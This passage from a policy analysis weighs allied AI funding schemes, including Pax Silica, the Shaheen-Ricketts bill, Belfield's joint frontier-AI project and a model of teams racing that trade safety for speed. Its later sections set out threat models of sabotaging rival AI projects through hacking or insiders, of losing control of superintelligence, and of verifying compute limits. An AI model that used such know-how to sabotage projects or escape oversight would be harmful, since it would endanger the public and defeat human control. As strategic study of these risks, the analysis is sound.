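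The price of computing supports Sofi's argument at the largest scale. Skipper estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $35 billion to $60 billion, so the $400 million pool in the worked example would pay for about 1 percent of one. But many military uses need far less computing. A coalition can adapt an existing model or train a drone to recognise targets on rented computers, and money does buy access for that work. Sofi also doesn't name an AUKUS project that stalled because Washington refused it computing time. He shows that the allies had no formal way to get that time in March 2026, but not how much this has harmed them.

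Sofi proposes that Congress make the Department of Energy offer AUKUS governments the kind of research agreement American companies already get. Washington would approve in advance work on agreed priorities, such as autonomous systems, and review other requests one by one. Models trained on Australian submarine data would stay under Australian control. Sofi admits this would be hard to arrange, partly because the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances. Australia would also have to trust that its data would remain its own on American machines.

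Silverberg and colleagues, writing before Genesis began, answer the objection about export rules by saying that funding and reform should proceed together. Companies, investors and military buyers need time to get to know one another, and Silverberg and colleagues say that work "cannot and need not wait" for new rules. They expect successful projects to strengthen the case for changing the law.

The reply is convincing for early work. An Australian company can develop and test a product for Australia's own forces before the export questions are settled, and the three governments agreed on their unmanned submarine project without a joint fund or a complete reform of the export rules. The reply is weaker once production starts. A company that borrowed from SPARK to build a factory would have to repay the loan even if an export licence arrived two years late, and a start-up with one product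 might not survive the wait. SPARK could reduce that risk by settling the licence before it lends, but the export rules would then limit how fast its first phase could move.

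## Pax Silica and the subsidy bill against Chinese AI exports

Washington has shown little interest in a joint defence technology fund, but it leads the Pax Silica coalition, which tries to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. The State Department has promised the coalition $250 million, and two senators want to spend another $500 million helping friendly governments buy American technology. Both sums are part of a contest over who supplies other countries with AI. Neither would pay for weapons, and the PLA's purchases are a poor guide to what the contest costs.

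### Who has joined Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Nine of them signed around the time of a June summit in Washington, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Union also joined that month, although France had at first opposed it, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A separate, looser document, the AI Opportunity Statement, has 35 signatories.

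Pax Silica's members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, computer chips, advanced manufacturing and data centres. Indian media saw it as a semiconductor group when India joined, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI.

The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, wants it to have "minimal bureaucracy", according to *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium* (Northey and Anchondo, 2026). Signing therefore doesn't make a country a contributor to a pooled fund.

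### The $250 million and the $1 trillion

In March 2026 Helberg announced an investment consortium linked to Pax Silica. Its first partners were SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and two state-owned funds, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. The United States would put in $250 million and administer the money.

Reports differ on how much the partners would add. Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*, an early version of a Bloomberg story, said Washington would seek up to $1 trillion in commitments. The updated version, Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), instead gave $1 trillion as the partners' "assets under management", which is everything they already invest, mostly in things unrelated to Pax Silica. Tom's Hardware gave a target of $4 trillion, but also reported Helberg's remark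 that the three founding investors together manage more than $1 trillion.

The $1 trillion therefore probably measures the partners' wealth. If they put 1 percent of it into joint projects, they would be investing $10 billion, 40 times the American contribution. Mubadala had not disclosed what it would invest, according to Rai.

The American money was not certain either. Three days after Helberg's announcement, the State Department said in a statement quoted by LatestLY that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million from foreign aid.

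| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 trillion | Investment hoped for from partners, or the assets they already manage | No contributions made public |
| $250 million | American contribution | Announced in March 2026, subject to Congress |
| About $50 million | Grants for a customs-tracking project | Offered in summer 2026, no award made public |

The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a call for applications, is the clearest sign of actual spending. It offers about $50 million, "pending availability of funds", for a system that would help Panama's customs service track chips, minerals and other AI supplies. AI would check shipping records and X-ray images for anomalies, and trusted shippers would get faster clearance. A second phase would extend the system to other countries. The money comes from an existing technology-security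 fund, so not all of the $250 million is new. Only American organisations could apply, and the department planned to start work on 30 September 2026.

Helberg's priorities for the consortium were minerals, logistics and energy, and it would not buy military AI. Even if Congress provides the full $250 million, that single payment would be less than the $286 million the United States would owe every year under the worked example of a matching fund.

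### The Shaheen-Ricketts bill

Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the *U.S. Technology Procurement and Access to Trusted Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 19 May 2026. The bill authorises $500 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2031, or about $83 million a year. An office in the State Department would use the money to help foreign governments choose, finance and install American technology. Eligible products include AI models, processors, cloud computing, cybersecurity software and undersea cables.

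The recipients would mostly be civilian agencies. Police and armed forces could get help only if they own and operate civilian critical infrastructure, so an ally could not use the programme to buy targeting software or drones.

The bill tells the State Department to seek a contribution from each buyer where practicable, but it doesn't set a subsidy rate, which leaves the split to negotiation. It also doesn't tie the budget to Chinese spending. The closest it comes to a matching rule is a yearly review, in which the department would add or remove technologies according to the security risk of a rival gaining significant market share in a partner country. China's sales could therefore change which technologies the programme supports.

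The $500 million may not be extra money. The bill requires it to come from funds available to the State Department, so other programmes would have to shrink unless Congress raises the department's budget.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill on 17 June with 23 other pieces of legislation, according to its *Read Out*. The committee reported an amended version to the full chamber on 27 July, according to U.S. Senate records. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

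### What China offers other countries

Supporters of subsidies for American exports fear that a country that buys Chinese AI will find it hard to stop. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai describe how a government could become dependent by building on Chinese networks and cloud services, training its staff to use them and adopting Chinese technical standards. Replacing any one part would then mean replacing others, and Beijing would gain political leverage. Their main example is Indonesia, where Huawei already dominates the 5G network and Alibaba and JD.com have invested heavily in online shopping.

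This market-share argument also has a military side. The bill's sponsors warn that Beijing could force suppliers to hand over data, and that governments using Chinese systems would find it harder to work securely with American ones.

The argument is stronger for networks and cloud services than for AI models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters. Anyone who has downloaded the model can run it on their own computers, and the developer can't switch it off. Brookings suggests keeping such models as a fallback in case a foreign supplier cuts off access to a closed one.

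In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Beijing's alternative framework for AI cooperation, with 29 founding members. He used the launch to promote China's open-weight technology. Cronin and Lai expect WAICO to bring training centres, technical standards and help with infrastructure. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns that the two initiatives could create separate digital worlds, though each government calls its own initiative "positive-sum".

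Most of the large sums on the Chinese side aren't export subsidies. *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (Alper, 2026) cites an estimate that China put $213 billion into its Belt and Road programme in 2025. That is more than 2,500 times the bill's average yearly funding, but Belt and Road is an infrastructure programme, and the estimate doesn't separate out AI.

China's state investment funds are more relevant. One, set up in early 2025, has 60 billion yuan (about $8.7 billion) for AI. The $138 billion guidance fund, which averages about $7 billion a year, also invests outside AI. These funds invest in Chinese companies. They may help a company charge less abroad by making its capital cheaper, but the money could just as well pay for research, a factory or sales within China. If 1 percent of the guidance fund's yearly average reached foreign buyers as lower prices,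 that would be $69 million, slightly less than the Shaheen-Ricketts programme would spend. At 10 percent, it would be more than eight times the American programme's spending. There appears to be no published estimate of the true share.

### Why the subsidy per sale is the better measure

A rule for matching military purchases starts from the rival's total, because the allies might have to face all the equipment it buys. A contest for customers is decided one contract at a time. What matters is how much it would take to change a particular buyer's mind:

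Subsidy needed = American price − Chinese price − extra the buyer would pay for the American product

Suppose a government wants an AI system for its ports. All the figures here are invented.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| American price | $50 million |
| Chinese supplier's normal price | $45 million |
| Chinese subsidy | $15 million |
| Price the buyer pays the Chinese supplier | $30 million |
| Extra the buyer would pay for the American system | $8 million |
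| American subsidy needed | $12 million |

Washington doesn't have to match the $15 million Chinese subsidy, because this buyer already puts some value on American security. A subsidy of $12 million per sale would be enough, so $500 million would pay for 41 contracts. If China cut its price by another $5 million, the American subsidy would have to rise to $17 million, and the same budget would pay for only 29.

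Suppliers can also compete on speed and service. The committee's version of the bill lists speed of purchase, training and maintenance among the reasons governments choose Chinese products. For some customers, faster export approval might matter more than a lower price. If quicker approval and better training were worth another $5 million to the buyer, the subsidy would fall to $7 million and the budget would cover 71 contracts.

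Suppose China subsidises 200 such sales at a total cost of $3 billion. A 25 percent matching rate would give the allies $750 million, enough for 62 contracts. But if only 20 of those buyers would consider an American system, the allies need just $240 million, so the rule would give them about three times what they need. It could also give them too little, if China subsidised only a few sales and many of its other customers were open to a better offer.

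Some of the money would go to governments that would have bought American anyway. If that were true of one subsidised contract in three, each contract actually won from China would cost $18 million instead of $12 million. The programme's officials would have an incentive to choose such buyers, because their purchases would look like successes in the annual report. The report would list the value of each partner's purchases, but the bill doesn't require an estimate of how many would have happened without the subsidy.

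The best argument for subsidies is that a first sale can lead to others. If the buyer renewed twice without help, the $12 million would have secured three contracts, at $4 million in subsidy each. But Beijing can make the same calculation and offer a larger discount on the first contract.

Free models don't fit this method well, because there may be no sale to count. A government can download a Chinese model and hire a local company to install it. An American subsidy would then have to compete with a free model, though the buyer would still need computers and technical support. Each download also costs China almost nothing, so an American discount would put little pressure on its budget.

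### The draft letter telling partners to choose

Washington can discourage countries from joining China's side instead of making its own technology cheaper. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, the letter calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

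The draft doesn't name China, but an American official said its point was that "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". The draft had no date, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it or change it first. No later report appears to show that it was sent.

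In the port system example, a threat of exclusion would work as well as the $12 million subsidy if losing access to Pax Silica cost the buyer at least that much. The coalition's own money is probably worth less than that to most members so far. The $50 million customs project is open to 21 countries and economies, which is about $2.4 million each if split equally. Losing access to American chips and models would be far more serious, but the reported passages contain no such threat.

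The department's own list of places eligible for the customs project is also hard to reconcile with the letter. It includes Kazakhstan and Indonesia, and Cronin and Lai say Indonesia quickly endorsed China's initiative. Washington seems to want some of these countries too much to exclude them.

### Whether middle powers should buy from one another

Brookings thinks Europe, Japan, South Korea and other "middle powers" have a third option. They can't match either superpower's investment. Private AI investment in the United States reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. But their governments are large customers. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and the EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion for large AI computing centres.

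Brookings therefore wants these governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in categories such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and to open their tenders to one another's companies. Half a percent of the EU's public purchasing would be €10 billion a year. Companies could borrow against the guaranteed orders, which Brookings compares to the launch orders for Airbus aircraft, and would gain data from real use. The plan would focus on power grids, hospitals, ports and other places where the supplier's legal jurisdiction can matter more than price.

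Recent events support its claim that relying on America is also risky. In June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models. The draft letter gives middle powers another reason to worry, because the word "duplicative" could cover a buying agreement among America's own allies.

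The plan would still be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible effort needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely sources could provide only tens of billions. Guaranteed purchases would fill only part of the gap. If the chosen suppliers charged 20 percent more than the cheapest bidder, buyers would pay €12 billion for what they could have bought for €10 billion, and the extra €2 billion would be a subsidy even if no budget listed it as one. World trade rules also restrict discrimination against foreign bidders, with exceptions for security.

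American advocates answer that the United States can offer both security and scale. Ricketts calls American technology "proven, reliable, and secure", unlike China's. Cronin and Lai want a dedicated American fund to finance AI infrastructure for trusted partners, with Japan, South Korea and others supplying some of the technology. They argue that the fund would help partners build their own capabilities and is not meant to force countries to choose Washington over Beijing. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the draft letter.

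The security argument is a good reason to avoid some Chinese suppliers, but not to prefer an American company to a Japanese or European one. The scale argument is harder to answer. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start for the middle powers, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia processors and will therefore depend on American export rules. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so even the industrial market that Brookings recommends already has a very large competitor.

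Middle powers probably can't avoid American chips, but they could still buy equipment and software for their ports or power grids from one another. The Shaheen-Ricketts bill might help, because it allows "trusted foreign" suppliers alongside American ones. But its stated purpose is to build lasting orders for American companies, and a Korean firm that won a subsidised contract would be taking business that the sponsors want for American firms.

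## The proposal for a shared allied project to build frontier AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western companies jointly train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Allies would help build the AI, whereas under the Shaheen-Ricketts bill they would be customers for American AI. Belfield wrote the proposal in September 2024, and no government appears to have adopted it. The project would be a pooled fund much larger than NATO's or the Drone Coalition's, and its budget would depend on the price of computing rather than on China's spending.

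### What the members would pay for

Most of the money would go on advanced chips, data centres and electricity. Belfield's list of possible members includes Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The members would begin with a pilot in which they would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large cluster of linked computers in the United States and train one model on it. If the pilot went well, they would decide on a bigger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers might later sell their newest products to the project first, which would lead AI companies to carry out their own largest training runs within it.

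His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access to the technology and contracts. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The cost estimate extrapolates from past growth in the computing used for training. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and the final run cost about $41 million. A cluster usually costs around ten times as much as a training run on it. Another 10,000-fold increase by 2030 would require tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power (as much as a city of a million people uses) and hundreds of billions of dollars. The next generation could cost more than $1 trillion. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if extra computing stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms made computing less important.

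If the project cost $300 billion over five years and the five states paid for all of it in the same shares as in the worked example, the United States would owe about $43 billion a year, Japan and Britain a little under $6 billion each, and Australia $2.8 billion. Australia's bill would be 150 times what it would owe under the matching fund. Companies would probably cover a large part of the cost, since they expect to profit from the models.

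### The advantages claimed and the two drawbacks

Belfield argues that Washington gains three things by including allies. They share the cost, so no single government has to borrow the whole sum. They supply things America lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, as well as British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. They also make the project safer, because a plan that several governments have to debate is harder to rush or misuse in secret.

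Using his own judgement, he ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility.

The first drawback is joint decision-making. If every member had a veto, the project could stall, and under majority voting the others could outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the United States to make the decisions and to inform or consult the other members, who could complain or leave. That arrangement would remove much of the safety advantage, because members without a vote couldn't stop a reckless training run, and a government that had already paid for part of a cluster in another country would be slow to leave.

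The second drawback is espionage. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States under American security, and points out that the country already shares its most sensitive intelligence with some of these allies. But strict security might require staff to accept intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without their phones, which would slow research and drive some of them away.

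### Private money and what a government fund could add

Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company" even for the largest corporations. Some companies have since committed sums of about that size. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A filing eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

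The payments run for almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The $400 million pool in the worked example would cover two days of the first year's payments. Anthropic also needs computers to serve its customers, so the sums don't measure military effort or the cost of training alone.

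These commitments weaken the argument that only governments working together can afford to build frontier AI, but they depend on revenue that hasn't arrived. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the payments due. It may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company bases its plans on a low-growth scenario so that it can meet its obligations. If investors lost confidence, the case for public money would be stronger.

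For now, a government fund could add little to the total, but it could pay for things that companies have less reason to buy, such as security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, and that none was likely to adopt the top two unless its competitors had to as well. Governments could also help obtain land, permits and power for data centres.

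Guaranteed access may matter more to the allies. When an American export order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, foreign customers had no right to keep using them. A project member could negotiate that right in advance. Belfield suggests that members could use the models over the internet or have licensed organisations run copies in their own countries. Only local copies would give them much protection, because the American government could cut off access to a cluster in the United States.

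### The case for getting there first

The strategic argument for a joint project is that a small lead in frontier AI might grow into a very large one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how this could happen, although it opposes a race. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a developer could run 10,000 copies of the best one, each working at perhaps 100 times human speed. If that sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year. A country that started a few months ahead could then be several years ahead of its rivals in weapons, codebreaking and everything else that research improves.

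*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment and the Hoover Institution, makes the best-known case for working as a coalition. In its summary, Carnegie calls on Washington to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". The paper itself focuses on defence. Zelikow and colleagues think "AI safety" has come to mean checking companies' products, and they want governments to prepare for hostile states and groups that use AI as a weapon.

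The Hoover Institution describes a plan with three circles of cooperation: a core group for coalition defence, the countries that produce AI, and a wider group worried about its risks. Governments would also need to be able to test powerful open-weight models themselves before release. A coalition could do much of this without owning the world's best model, and for far less than hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still need access to models close to the frontier, since it can't prepare for attacks it has never seen.

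### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Richardson's equations describe rivals who keep raising their spending. A race for AI could be dangerous even if nobody spent more, because each side can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice.

They assume that several teams compete and that the first to finish takes everything:

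- n is the number of teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

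In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it d × se/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins with lower safety it is more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

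s = μ/(en)

When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as having the largest possible lead in capability. In this case, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, rising to 80 percent with five rivals. The table also gives results for better-informed teams, using the paper's other formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
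|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If μ is 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two bitter rivals to 0.5 percent with five.

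The percentages follow from invented inputs, so they aren't forecasts. In the simplified model, second place is worth nothing in itself, nobody can inspect a rival or make a deal, and precautions always slow a team down, though real developers sometimes find that a safer AI system is also easier to sell. The incentive is still plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

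The effect of an allied project depends on whether it replaces existing teams or joins them. If it reduced five bitter rivals to two, the risk in the simplest case would fall from 80 to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers for this reason. If it became a sixth competitor, the risk would rise to 83 percent. Belfield wants the pilot to work with private developers but would have it absorb their projects only in its fourth phase, so the pilot might spend years as an extra team.

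Supporters of a joint project also reply that a clear lead makes caution affordable, and the model supports them. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 produces a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 produces almost no precautions. This is awkward for a matching rule. A coalition that matched China so exactly that neither side was ahead would have created the most dangerous position in the model. (Equal budgets don't guarantee equal capability, of course.)

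### Whether a bid for dominance invites sabotage

If one side gains a large lead, the other may attack the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this objection to a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested such a project, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

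Rivals would have a reason to stop the project, because its owner could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Their spies could bribe or blackmail staff, and their hackers could secretly spoil a training run or openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they could fire missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, could raise the total cost into the hundreds of billions, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

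Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They also want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more of their own chips and drones. A coalition fund that bought drones would therefore fit their strategy, but a joint attempt to reach superintelligence first would not.

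Belfield replies that including allies makes a project less threatening. An American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if several other governments helped run the AI. The members could also show China edited versions of their risk assessments and test results. These measures might calm fears of a sudden strike, but they do less about the fear of permanent inferiority, because Belfield would keep China out of the project and away from the best chips. He also accepts that a state that can't win the race might threaten cyberattacks or missile strikes.

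A second reply is that the threat of sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that AI could improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage would stop working. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left, and the standoff would be very unstable. That is a good reason not to rely on the standoff, but it hardly shows that building the data centre would be safe.

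It is also difficult to tell a threatening project from an ordinary business. Anthropic and its competitors are already buying computers on the scale Belfield had in mind, and they use many of the same machines to serve customers. A state willing to attack an allied project would have to decide whether to attack the companies too. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to tell the two apart, which the rivals would have to agree to.

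### Agreed limits as an alternative

The other way to avoid falling behind is for both sides to accept limits. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants there also proposed that governments, companies and charities pool money for shared regional stocks of AI chips, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

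The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In September he had warned that voluntary pauses would fail if they were isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

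China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but on very little else. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Reports differ on whether the two countries also agreed to create an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says they did, while *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports only a plan to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. Mills also quotes Trump saying he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

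The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both sides kept the promise, it wouldn't limit how much they spend or how capable their systems become. It would also be hard to check, because an outsider can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approves its targets.

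The companies are divided too. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relies mainly on self-regulation.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could last. Armed forces want abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Verification looks more feasible for large training runs than for weapons, because the runs need enormous, visible data centres. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that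 AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets to people, though they call this idea speculative.

### Whether spending helps or spoils a negotiation

People who want limits disagree about whether to spend first. Supporters of spending first argue that a rival has little reason to negotiate with a coalition it expects to beat, and that a serious project would give the coalition something to give up in return. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that governments will break treaties not backed by the threat of force, and that the ability to sabotage a rival's project gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Belfield thinks a joint project could become the main site for such inspections, since its members would already have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use.

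The argument against the project is that spending can make the coalition less willing to stop and the rival less willing to believe that it will. Anthropic, for example, may owe money for computers it doesn't use. A coalition with similar contracts would lose billions by accepting a limit, and its suppliers would lobby against one. The project could also increase hostility. In the race model with two well-informed teams, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

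Under a matching rule, the coalition's fund would shrink if China spent less, so the rule amounts to an offer of mutual cuts. Churchill made Germany a similar offer in 1912, and it failed even though each side could count the other's ships. If China announced a cut in military AI spending, the allies could check it only against an estimate.

Money that governments have promised but not yet spent is probably the better bargaining chip, because they can still withdraw it with little loss. Belfield's plan would suit this kind of bargaining, since its members would decide on each new cluster separately. They could offer to delay the next cluster if China delayed its own, and each side could use satellites to check whether the other was building a site that needs as much electricity as a city.
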